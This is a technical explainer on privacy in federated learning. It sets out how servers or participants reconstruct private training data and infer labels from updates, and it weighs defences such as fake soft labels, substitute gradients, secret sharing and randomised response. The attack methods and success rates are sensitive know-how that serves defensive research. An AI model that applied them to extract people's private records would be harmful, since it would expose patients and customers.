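# Fake Labels and Obfuscated Updates as Privacy Defences in Federated Learning

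## How training updates reveal private data

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. Each party computes on its records locally and sends out only the result, called an update. Google introduced the method for data on mobile phones, and it appeals to hospitals and banks that cannot pool their files. But the update still depends on the party's data, and an observer can often work backwards from the update to that data. Fake labels and obfuscated updates are defences against such an observer. An honest party trains on partly false labels, adds artificial examples or distorts what it sends, while trying not to spoil the shared model.

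The risk of leakage has already affected a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the national privacy authority concluded that each provider's model weights might contain sensitive information that the other could extract, and the project ended without an extension.

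### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, described the standard procedure. A server sends the current parameters to a random selection of parties. Each party runs its own examples through the model, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the predictions are) and derives the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would grow if that parameter grew. In the simpler version, FedSGD, the party sends this gradient back. The server averages the gradients, with more weight for parties that have more examples, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

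new w = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

Here w stands for the parameters, gₖ for the gradient from party k, nₖ for the number of examples that party has, n for the total number of examples, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The next round then begins.

The more common version, FedAvg, reduces communication. Each party takes many such steps on its own and sends only its final parameters, which the server averages. For example, a party with 600 examples that uses batches of 50 and goes through its data five times takes 60 steps before it sends anything.

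Although no gradient leaves the party, the server can estimate one by subtracting the parameters it sent out from those it gets back. In *AGIC*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022) divide this difference by the negative of the learning rate and treat the result as the gradient of one large batch. The approximation holds as long as the parameters change very little from step to step. It worked well in their experiments at a learning rate of 0.0001, but they advise against using it at 0.01.

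McMahan and colleagues saw part of the problem from the start. They noted in a footnote that, for a simple model with one feature per word, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed.

### Horizontal and vertical settings

So far, every party has held complete examples, with both features and label. This is horizontal federated learning, in which the parties hold different examples with the same features. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two regional banks, which share few customers but record much the same information about each. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same examples. The paper's example is a bank and an e-commerce company in the same city. Most residents use both, but the bank records their income, spending and credit, while the company records what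 they browse and buy. The two could jointly train a model to predict purchases.

In the vertical setting, usually only one party has the labels. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, call it the active party and the others passive parties. The parties first match their customer lists using a cryptographic technique that does not reveal the customers they don't share. Then, for each batch, every party runs its features through its local model, and the passive parties send their outputs to the active party. The active party combines all the outputs into predictions, computes the loss from the labels, and sends each passive party the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's output, which the passive party uses to update its local model. Although the passive party never receives a label, the gradient depends on the labels and contains a separate set of values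 for each customer in the batch.

### Why the last layer gives away a label

Most classifiers end in the same way. The last layer produces a score zᵢ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class c. In terms of the scores, that is

loss = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

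Differentiating the first term with respect to one score, zᵢ, gives −1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Differentiating the second term gives pᵢ for every class. So the gradient for each wrong class is its predicted probability, and the gradient for the true class is its predicted probability minus 1. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true class has a negative gradient.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three classes, and class 1 is the true one, the gradient is −0.8, 0.5, 0.3. Only the value for class 1 is negative, which reveals the true label even though the model's best guess was class 2. The leak therefore does not depend on the model being accurate.

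A party sends gradients for parameters, not for scores, but *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the parameter gradients still reveal the label. The gradient for the weights that lead to score i equals the gradient for that score multiplied by the outputs of the previous layer. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never make those outputs negative, so the weight gradient keeps the sign of the score gradient. For example, if the score gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and the previous layer outputs 1 and 2, the three rows of the weight gradient are (−0.8, −1.6), (0.5, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.6). If the layer also adds a constant to each score, called a bias, the gradient for the bias equals the gradient for the score. In 1,000 trials on each of three image datasets, choosing the label with the negative gradient was right every time, while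 the older method of searching for image and label together was right between 79.1% and 89.9% of the time.

The rule needs the gradient of a single example, because averaging over a batch can hide the negative signs. If a second example has the same predicted probabilities but class 2 as its true class, its gradient is 0.2, −0.5, 0.3. Averaging this with the first example's gradient gives −0.3, 0, 0.3, so the entry for class 2 is no longer negative. The share of each class in the batch can still be recovered, however. The entry for a class equals its average predicted probability minus its share of the batch, so anyone who can estimate that probability can solve for the share.

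*See through Gradients* (2021) extended label recovery to batches by assuming that no label occurs twice. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) dropped that assumption. The server runs a small auxiliary dataset through the model to estimate how much probability it puts on wrong classes, then solves a least-squares problem for the number of examples in each class. For parties that train over several passes, the server also simulates how those probabilities drift between the parameters it sent and those it received. The method had near-perfect accuracy on untrained models and still outperformed earlier methods on well-trained ones. It recovers a count for each class rather than a label for each example, but the counts may be enough to expose private information if the classes are diagnoses.

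In the vertical setting, a passive party receives a separate gradient for each customer, so it does not face the averaging problem. If the active party only sums the parties' outputs and applies softmax, the only negative entry in each customer's gradient is at the position of that customer's label.

### Gradient inversion

Recovering the example itself takes more work. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, treated it as a search. The attacker has the model's parameters and the gradient g that a party sent. It starts from random noise as a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′, computes the gradient that this pair would have produced, and measures how far that gradient lies from g. Then it adjusts the dummy pair, leaving the model alone, to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*,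 write the general problem as

minimise over x′ and y′: D(∇L(x′, y′), g) + λ · R(x′)

where ∇L(x′, y′) is the gradient from the dummy pair and D is a distance between gradients. R is an image prior, a penalty on inputs that do not look like natural pictures, and λ sets its weight. Zhu and colleagues used the squared distance and no prior. They recovered small images almost pixel for pixel, and sentences from a conference web page nearly word for word. Their networks were untrained, and for the images they had also replaced components that made the search difficult.

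Searching for the input and label together is hard, so later attacks generally read the label off the last layer's gradient first and then search only for the input. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) also changed how the distance between gradients is measured. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the example, so they used cosine distance, which compares only directions. Their prior was total variation, which penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. They reconstructed recognisable photographs from the gradients of deep, trained networks. When the gradient was averaged over 100 images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the object. Local training also gave little protection, since 100 local steps on a single image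 did not degrade the result.

Larger batches and higher resolution make the search harder. Guo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of batch size and of resolution, although the proof assumes a better-behaved objective than neural networks generally have. Researchers disagree about how often such attacks would succeed against the models that organisations deploy.

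For some networks, the server can calculate the input without a search. If the first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron in it receives the whole input, then an example x contributes c · x to a neuron's weight gradient and c to its bias gradient, so dividing the first by the second returns x exactly. In a batch, this works only for an example that activates some neuron no other example activates. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends the method by subtracting each recovered example from the gradient, which leaves further examples alone at some neuron, and repeating until no more can be recovered. A server that only observed honest training recovered 94–100% of the ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128, each with its correct label, and a complete batch of 64 tabular records. The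 attack needs a fully connected first layer followed by ReLU, which image classifiers rarely have.

To judge a reconstruction, researchers compare it with the original, mostly by three measures:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale in decibels; lower means better privacy.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images; lower means better privacy.
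- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, is the distance between the two images in the internal features of a trained neural network; higher means better privacy.

On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an average squared error of 0.01 corresponds to 20 decibels. Geiping and colleagues' attack reached 20.12 decibels on one trained network, and 15.13 when they switched back to squared distance. A higher score does not always mean a better-looking image, since on another architecture their reconstructions scored 19.83 decibels before training and 13.95 after it, yet the second set looked better.

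### Membership inference

Sometimes the attacker already has a record and wants to know only whether a party trained on it. If a hospital trains only on records of patients with a particular disease, learning that a patient's record was used reveals that the patient has the disease. *United We Defend* (2026) defines this attack, membership inference, as a function that takes a record and a set of model parameters and returns 1 if the record was in the target party's training data, and 0 otherwise.

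Such a function can do better than guessing because models overfit. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) explains that models often show higher confidence or lower loss on records from their own training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) turned this into a general attack method. The attacker trains "shadow" models on similar data, knowing which records went into each, and then trains a classifier to distinguish their outputs for those records from their outputs for others. Federated learning gives the observer more evidence, because it receives a new snapshot of the model every round and can track how the model's response to one record changes.

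### Who the attacker may be

The server is the attacker in most of this literature, because it receives each party's update separately, round after round. Authors usually assume it is honest-but-curious: it follows the protocol but tries to infer private data from what it receives. Geiping and colleagues note that reconstructing the data becomes nearly trivial for a malicious server that can redesign the model, for instance by placing a fully connected layer at the front. Guo and colleagues argue, however, that the parties can easily detect such tampering.

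An eavesdropper needs only the update to mount an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) considers an attacker who has partly compromised a party's device and picks up the update before it leaves, so a secure connection to the server doesn't help. Other participants ordinarily see only the combined model, but Zhu and colleagues point out that when there is no server and neighbours exchange gradients directly, any participant can attack its neighbours. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) adds a privacy auditor to those who might carry out an attack.

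In the vertical setting, the parties hold different data, and each may try to infer the other's. *FedAdOb* (2024) describes both attacks. The active party tries to reconstruct a passive party's features, and a passive party tries to infer the active party's labels from the gradients it receives or from the local model it trained with them.

### Secure aggregation, differential privacy and deception

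Two better-known protections are the main alternatives to misleading the observer. One of them, secure aggregation, hides each individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) starts from the fact that the server needs only the sum of the updates. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a protocol in which each pair of parties agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the true values are 3 and 5 and the mask is 40, the server receives 43 and −35, and the sum is still 8. The protocol still works if up to a third of the devices drop out midway. It leaves the sum itself unchanged, and Li, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) that an attacker can still draw inferences from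 the sum.

Differential privacy limits what any observer can learn about one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameter epsilon (ε) if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in a single record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(B) ∈ S]

At ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11. At ε = 5, the limit is about 148, which is a very weak guarantee. In practice, the party or the server caps the length of the gradient and adds random noise. Geiping and colleagues concluded that provable differential privacy was the only way to guarantee security, but acknowledged that it significantly reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues also say that the noise required for meaningful guarantees reduces accuracy.

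That drawback is much of the reason for trying deception. Defences that use fake labels, decoy data, mixed parameters or distorted gradients all try to send updates that can still train the model but mislead an observer. The simplest case is a swapped label. In the three-class example, the sign rule recovers whichever label went into the loss, so a party that swaps class 1 for class 3 before training produces the gradient 0.2, 0.5, −0.7, and the observer infers class 3. But the server trains on that same gradient, and enough swaps would teach the model the wrong classes. The party therefore needs a deception that does little damage to the model and still works when the attacker knows about it and adapts.

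## Fake soft labels in vertical federated learning

*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) showed that a passive party can infer labels from the gradient of its local model averaged over a batch, which is commonly presumed safe to share. The passive party sees only this average when homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, protects individual customers' gradients. The active party encrypts those gradients, the passive party combines them with its own data without being able to read them, and a trusted third party decrypts only the averaged result. As a defence, the paper proposed the confusional autoencoder (CoAE), with which the active party trains on a fake soft label in place of each true one.

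### Recovering labels from a batch average

Suppose a batch contains B customers, and the last layer of the passive party's local model turns M numbers per customer into a score for each class. The passive party computes those M numbers itself, so it knows the matrix A that lists them, with one row per customer. It does not know the matrix U, which holds the score gradients, with one column per customer. Apart from a division by B, the gradient it receives for the last layer is

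Q = U · A

For each class, this gives M equations in B unknowns. The equations have exactly one solution if B is no larger than the rank of A, which is true when no customer's row is a weighted sum of the others. The passive party then has every customer's score gradient, and the negative entry in each gradient marks that customer's label.

For example, a model might predict probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for each of two customers, whose true classes are 1 and 2. Their score gradients for class 2 are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out in a plain average. But if the passive party's rows for them are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the class 2 row of Q is 0.5 · (1, 0) − 0.5 · (1, 1) = (0, −0.5). Only the second customer contributes to the second number, so that customer's gradient must be −0.5, and the first customer's must be 0.5 for the first number to be 0. The negative value shows that the second customer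 belongs to class 2.

A larger batch leaves more than one solution, but the attacker can rule out many of them because each customer's gradient must sum to zero and have exactly one negative entry. The attacker needs only the position of that entry. Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore used a form of gradient inversion in which the passive party searches for the labels and active-party outputs that would have produced the real gradient.

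They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each party holding half of every image. It recovered 97.7% of the labels at a batch size of 128 and 89.3% at 2,048. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 99.9% and 92.2%. The attacker followed the protocol and needed no labelled examples.

### Encoding and decoding the labels

CoAE consists of two small neural networks that the active party trains on randomly generated labels. The encoder turns a true label y into a fake soft label ỹ, and the decoder turns ỹ into a reconstruction ŷ of the true label. Training minimises

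L = CE(y, ŷ) − λ₁ · CE(y, ỹ) − λ₂ · H(ỹ)

where CE is the cross-entropy and H is the entropy, which is highest when a soft label spreads its weight evenly. The first term penalises the decoder for failing to recover the true label. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards fake labels that lie far from the true ones. Liu, Zou and colleagues group these two as a contrastive loss. The third term rewards fake labels that spread their weight over several classes, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

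A fixed swap of "dog" and "cat" would satisfy the first two terms, since it is always wrong and easy to reverse. However, the passive party would see the same false label on every dog, so learning the true label of one dog would expose all the others. With only two classes, it would expose the cats too. The entropy term is meant to prevent this by making a dog's label, for example, about half dog and half cat. The two soft labels must still differ slightly, because the decoder could not tell dogs from cats if both were exactly (0.5, 0.5).

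An example with three classes shows the effect on the gradient. Let the encoder produce these soft labels:

- class 1: (0.10, 0.45, 0.45)
- class 2: (0.45, 0.10, 0.45)
- class 3: (0.45, 0.45, 0.10)

The score gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the soft label. For a customer in class 1 with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the true label would give −0.8, 0.5, 0.3. The fake label gives 0.10, 0.05, −0.15, so the attacker infers class 3. For a second customer in class 1, with predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the fake label gives 0.10, −0.15, 0.05, so the attacker infers class 2 and wrongly concludes that the two customers belong to different classes.

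After training, the joint model predicts soft labels. If it outputs (0.15, 0.42, 0.43) for a new customer, the active party uses the decoder to recover the true prediction, class 1. The passive party does not have the decoder.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, when the CoAE lacked the entropy term, the attacker recovered mostly one wrong label per class, much as in the dog and cat swap. With the entropy term, the attacker recovered several different labels for images of the same class. But the encoder has no random input, so every image in a class still gets the same soft label.

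### Accuracy and attack success

Besides the batch attack, the passive party can infer labels through *model completion*, which Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*. The passive party adds a small classifier to the end of the local model it has trained with the active party's help, then fine-tunes the combination on a few labelled examples. The finished model can predict a label for any customer whose features the passive party holds, including customers who were never in the training set.

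Liu, Zou and colleagues ran both attacks against several defences on CIFAR-10. The batch attack used batches of 2,048, and the model completion attacker had 40 labelled images, four per class. Ranges show results across different weights on the entropy term.

| Defence | Labels recovered by batch attack | Model accuracy | Labels recovered by model completion | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
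| None | 89.3% | 81.5% | 69.8% | 81.1% |
| Random noise | 14.4% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 51.7% |
| Sparsification | 87.4% | 18.2% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| Discretised gradients | 89.0% | 71.1% | 25.2% | 67.1% |
| CoAE | 24.7–29.7% | 80.3–80.6% | 64.2–66.1% | 79.7–80.4% |
| CoAE and discretised gradients | 6.0–6.1% | 72.5–79.1% | 28.0–53.7% | 73.7–80.1% |

CoAE hid most of the labels from the batch attack and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding noise hid more labels, but the resulting model misclassified over half of the images. Sparsification, which keeps only the largest gradient entries, ruined the model and still leaked most of the labels.

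The MARVELL defence adds noise shaped to hide the differences between two classes' gradients. It works only with two classes, so it needed a separate test. On two-class data, CoAE kept attack success low at about the same model accuracy, while changing MARVELL's noise setting made little difference to its results. The comparison is not quite fair to MARVELL because, according to the survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues, it was tailored to attacks that separate two classes by the length or direction of individual gradients, not to batch inversion.

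When the passive party could see individual gradients, the sign rule recovered at most 0.1% of the labels under CoAE. But random guessing would get 10% right, so an attacker who knew about the defence could rule out whichever class the rule picked. With only two classes, if the rule were always wrong, the attacker could recover every label by reversing its answers.

The researchers also tried a backdoor attack, in which the passive party swaps encrypted gradients between examples so that the model misclassifies inputs carrying a chosen mark. CoAE blocked the attack only when it included the entropy term. Without that term, the attack still succeeded, because a plain label swap changes the marked examples in the same way as all the others.

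CoAE's main weakness is that it barely reduced the success of model completion. The local model still learns to separate the classes, whatever labels the active party uses, and an attacker needs only a few labelled examples to match the classes to their true labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design CoAE for attackers with such examples, and recommend combining it with discretised gradients. Discretisation rounds each gradient entry to one of a few levels, 12 in their test. This removes detail that the local model would learn from but keeps the signs, so on its own discretisation does little against the batch attack.

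The combination worked fairly well against the ordinary version of model completion. At one setting, the attacker recovered 31.7% of the labels and the model kept 79.3% accuracy. The combination did much worse against an active version, in which the passive party manipulates its own training so that the joint model relies more on its features. With the same number of labelled images, this attack recovered 74.1% of the labels without a defence. The combination reduced that to 55.0% at a setting where model accuracy fell to 67.4%, but only to 68.7% at a setting where accuracy was 80.2%.

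### Several soft labels for each class

He, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *LabObf*, argue that CoAE only blurs the boundaries between classes, and that the local model's output still strongly indicates the true class. Their defence gives each class several soft labels, each a single number, and interleaves the numbers of different classes. A customer in class 0 might get 0.1 or 0.6, and one in class 1 might get 0.3 or 0.9. Two customers in class 0 can then have targets further apart than customers in different classes, so training does less to make the local model group customers by class.

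This creates a problem for the joint model too, because nothing in a customer's data indicates which of the two soft labels to predict. LabObf solves this by having each party add a column of random numbers between 0 and 200 to its features. The active party then sums the two random numbers for each customer. A sum of up to 200 selects the first soft label, and a larger sum selects the second. If a customer in class 0 has 70 at one party and 150 at the other, the sum is 220 and the target is 0.6. At prediction time, the active party picks the class with the nearest soft label, so an output of 0.55 means class 0.

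Both parties need a random column, because when only the active party had one, the passive party's outputs still clustered by true class. The passive party could report false random numbers, but this reduced model accuracy on one dataset from 73.84% to 50.25%, which would also hurt the attacker's interests.

He et al. tested model completion with 90 to 200 labelled examples. They also measured how well the attacker did with those examples but without the jointly trained local model.

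| Dataset | Model accuracy without and with LabObf | Attack on undefended model | Attack from labelled examples alone | Attack under LabObf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (2 classes) | 77.90%, 73.16% | 63.03% | 61.27% | 50.35% |
| Bank (2 classes) | 86.91%, 85.32% | 59.56% | 55.34% | 52.44% |
| CovType (7 classes) | 76.91%, 68.20% | 57.23% | 54.03% | 43.71% |
| Fault (3 classes) | 82.89%, 74.36% | 74.22% | 69.03% | 60.17% |

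LabObf pushed attack accuracy below what the labelled examples alone could achieve. But an attacker who suspected the defence could discard the misleading local model and use only the examples. The advantage LabObf can reliably remove is therefore the gap between the two middle columns, which is 1.8 to 5.2 percentage points. On three of the four datasets, LabObf reduced model accuracy by more than that gap.

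The same paper explains why a defence should not trust what the passive party sends. An earlier method, Discorloss, penalises correlation between the passive party's outputs and the labels, and reduced attack accuracy on Epsilon from 62.73% to 51.42%. He and colleagues had the attacker append four extra numbers to each output, chosen to cancel the measured correlation while leaving the useful part intact. This raised attack accuracy to 59.04%.

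### Soft labels with substitute gradients

*LADSG* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines soft labels with two other protections. The active party keeps a "teacher" network, a moving average of the main model that estimates the probability of each class. For each customer, the active party takes the teacher's top k classes, gives the first a weight of 1 − ε, and divides ε equally among the rest. With k = 3 and ε = 0.4, the top three classes get weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

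Unlike CoAE, this method leaves the most weight on the teacher's top prediction, which will usually be the true class. In the earlier example, with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score gradient would be −0.4, 0.3, 0.1, and the sign rule would still pick class 1. So the soft labels alone do not stop an attacker who can see score gradients.

LADSG therefore also replaces the gradients. The active party draws random values that resemble past gradients, tests each draw's direction and statistical distance against the real gradient, and reorders the values of a draw that passes to match the order of the real gradient's. An earlier defence, FLSG, also sent substitute gradients but tested only their direction. A third component discards any gradient above a fixed length to catch passive parties that manipulate their training.

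Across six datasets, including loan records and breast tissue images, LADSG reduced the success of three label inference attacks by 30–60%, with an accuracy loss below 5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the substitute gradients. On CIFAR-10, attack accuracy was 32.5% with soft labels alone, 29.0% with substitute gradients alone, and 27.0% with everything combined.

### Hiding the local model instead

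*VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defends against model completion by preventing the passive party from owning the whole model, instead of using fake labels. The attack works because the passive party normally ends up owning a model that has learned to extract features relevant to the labels.

The method uses secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces that reveal nothing individually. A parameter of 5 might become 12 at one party and −7 at the other. The two parties can still add and multiply the split numbers jointly, so the layer trains almost as usual. But the passive party never sees its real parameters, so it cannot fine-tune a working model from its pieces.

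Splitting every layer would be slow, so the active party chooses which ones to hide. It trains a "shadow" copy of the passive party's model on a small auxiliary dataset, typically 1–5% the size of the original, and runs model completion against the copy after each pass through the data. It then hides layers, starting with those with the largest gradients so far, until the estimated attack accuracy falls below a limit it has set.

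Tan and colleagues compared VMask with 12 other defences, but not with CoAE. With a common image network on CIFAR-10, the model completion attack recovered 72.87% of labels without a defence and 17.52% under VMask, which lowered model accuracy only from 92.11% to 92.01%. The attack recovered 59.71% of labels under KDk, another defence that uses soft labels from a teacher network, and 57.56% under randomised response, which flips labels at random.

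The protection slows training. For DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters, total training took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, but one pass through CIFAR-10 took 318.6 seconds instead of about 14. The active party must also know the architecture of the passive party's model and have suitable auxiliary data. Batches must be small, because if a batch has at least as many examples as a hidden layer has inputs, the passive party may be able to calculate the hidden parameters from the layer's inputs and outputs, using the same kind of linear equations as in the batch attack.

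### Guessing the mapping without any labels

Model completion needs a few labelled examples. In March 2026, Jiang, Fu and colleagues showed in *LEA* (label enumeration attack) that a passive party can sometimes infer labels without any. The passive party first uses its own features to sort its customers into as many clusters as there are classes. If the clusters match the classes, it then only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster.

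The attacker tries every possible assignment. For each one, it trains a copy of its local model for one round and compares the resulting gradient with the one it received in the real first round. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In one test on tumour records with two classes, the correct assignment scored 0.996 and the wrong one −0.438. The attacker does all of this on its own computer, so the active party has nothing to detect.

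Testing all 3,628,800 possible assignments for ten classes would have taken about three years. A faster version handles two clusters at a time and needs only 190 models, which took 82 minutes. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, it recovered 94.0% of the labels when the active party only summed the parties' outputs. It recovered 82.8% when the active party had trainable layers, but this setting required the attacker and the active party to start their top layers with positive parameters.

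The attack depends heavily on how well the features separate the classes. On a credit dataset, an attacker with only one of the ten features correctly clustered 48.7% of customers and inferred 50.8% of labels, no better than chance. With more than two features, clustering accuracy rose to 93.2% and attack accuracy to about 85.7%. Adding noise to the gradients did little to stop the attack, because the correct assignment usually remained the closest match even when the noise clearly damaged the model.

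Jiang and colleagues then tested a label-mapping table, which is the dog and cat swap extended to any number of classes. The active party permutes the labels before training and reverses the permutation when it makes predictions. The attack now finds the false labels, and its accuracy drops to that of random guessing. However, the table fails in two cases:

- The attacker has a few labelled examples. Each one is likely to reveal the label of its whole cluster, and with two classes, knowing one cluster settles the other.
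- Some classes are much larger than others. In the credit data, one class was about ten times the size of the other, so the attacker could match clusters to labels by size alone.

Jiang and colleagues did not test CoAE. Its soft labels might disrupt the comparison of gradients, since the attack tries only ordinary labels. But CoAE does not change the passive party's features, so the clusters would remain, and so would the risk from a known label or an unusually large class.

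### When features and labels already match

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (March 2026) that if clustering alone can recover most labels, joint training may not be the main source of the leak. They examined two attacks, clustering of the local model's outputs and model completion, and concluded that both succeed largely because the features already align with the labels. For example, images of the digit 7 resemble each other even without labels.

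Liu, Xu and colleagues first measured the mutual information between the labels and each layer's output, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Across five image datasets, the highest value in the active party's top model was 13 to 307 times the highest value in the passive parties' local models. The gap grew as more passive parties joined and each held fewer features. They call this *model compensation*, meaning that the local models mostly extract features and the top model is more responsible for mapping them to labels.

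They also offer a proof that mutual information increases with depth, but it treats the labels as the network's output. True labels exist beforehand, and processing a party's features cannot add information about them. The top model can have more information about the labels than any one party because it combines the parties' outputs. Within a single local model, later layers can only make the label easier to extract.

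To test the alignment directly, the researchers merged the original classes into broader ones, such as odd and even digits, and retrained the joint model. Its accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, but the reported success of model completion on MNIST fell from 93.90% to 18.66%.

That drop is misleading because the second figure is a rescaled accuracy. Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so Liu, Xu and colleagues converted the results to the scale of the original task, in which guessing is right 10% of the time. For odd and even digits, they divided attack accuracy by 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and multiplied it by 10%. A perfect attack would therefore score only 20%, and a score of 18.66% means the attacker could still tell odd digits from even ones 93.3% of the time.

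Other results support the argument better. On photographs of house numbers, the clustering attack was about twice as accurate as guessing on the original task and slightly worse than guessing on the broadest one. So alignment seems to matter for clustering, but the experiment does not show that model completion fails without it.

The paper also proposes a defence that needs no false labels: moving layers from the passive party's local model to the active party's top model. On CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs in ten classes, moving three layers reduced the success of clustering from 44.31% to 13.78% and of model completion from 52.75% to 26.48%, with almost no change in model accuracy. On MNIST, model completion fell only from 96.46% to 93.90%, as expected when the raw features already reveal the classes. Moving layers also reduced attack success when combined with CoAE. But a shorter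 local model disguises its input less, so the active party may find it easier to reconstruct the passive party's private features from that model's outputs.

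## Randomly flipped labels with a formal guarantee

CoAE gives every image in a class the same soft label, and the only evidence of how well this hides the true label is experimental. Randomised response is older and simpler, and it puts a mathematical limit on what any observer can learn about a label. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. If people answer at random some of the time, no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. In machine learning, the party with the labels replaces some of them at random before training.

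### How randomised response works

With K classes and a privacy parameter ε, the party keeps each true label with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other classes, all equally likely. With ten classes, the true label survives about 23% of the time at ε = 1, 69% at ε = 3 and 94% at ε = 5.

At ε = 1 most of the labels are wrong, but a model can still learn from them. Of 1,000 photographs of dogs, about 232 keep the label "dog", while each of the nine other classes gets about 85. "Dog" is still the most common label for images that look like dogs, so with enough examples the model learns to predict it.

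The attacker is worse off because it wants the label of one particular image. Each wrong class comes up with probability 1 / (e^ε + K − 1), so an image of a dog is e^ε times as likely as an image of a cat to end up with the label "dog", or about 2.7 times at ε = 1. An attacker who uses the sign rule to read "dog" off a gradient gets only that much evidence from the label, whatever its computing power or background knowledge.

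Label differential privacy makes this a general requirement for a training algorithm. *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) defines it by the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, except that the two datasets differ only in the label of one example rather than in a whole record. The same limit applies to everything the party computes from the flipped labels, including its gradients and the finished model, because later processing cannot recover what the flipping removed.

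Flipping labels does not protect the features. Ghazi and colleagues had in mind cases such as online advertising, where the advertising company already knows which advert a person saw and only the purchase is private. Vertical federated learning is similar, since the passive party already holds its own features. But in the horizontal setting, the server's operator could still reconstruct a photograph by gradient inversion and identify the label by looking at it. A server that screens for malicious updates may also wrongly flag updates trained on flipped labels as attempts to poison the model.

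### Flipping once and remembering the result

Training goes through the same examples many times, and flipping the labels afresh on each pass could expose the true ones. In split learning, a form of vertical federated learning, the parties hold successive parts of one neural network. Both parties know which example each gradient belongs to, as *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021) points out, so a passive party could collect all the flipped labels for one example. After 100 passes with ten classes at ε = 1, the true label would have come up about 23 times and each wrong one 8 or 9 times, so the most common label would almost certainly be the true one.

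The formal guarantee weakens with each fresh flip of the same label because the ε values of separate releases add up. After 100 flips at ε = 1, the guarantee is only ε = 100, which is practically no protection. Ghazi and colleagues avoid this by flipping each label once and reusing the result in every training pass. For the same reason, a party that uses the same customers in a second project should reuse the flipped labels from the first.

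### Randomised Response with Prior

Plain randomised response gives every wrong class the same chance, however implausible it is. If a picture obviously shows an animal, labelling it "truck" some of the time adds noise for no good reason. Ghazi and colleagues' improvement, Randomised Response with Prior, first narrows down the classes for each example:

1. The party gets a probability for each class (the prior) from a source that has not used this example's label, and ranks the classes.
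2. For each k from 1 to K, it adds up the probabilities of the top k classes and multiplies the sum by e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). This is the chance that the true label survives if the party uses only those k classes.
3. It chooses the k with the highest result.
4. If the true label is among the top k classes, the party applies randomised response to those classes. If not, it picks one of them at random.

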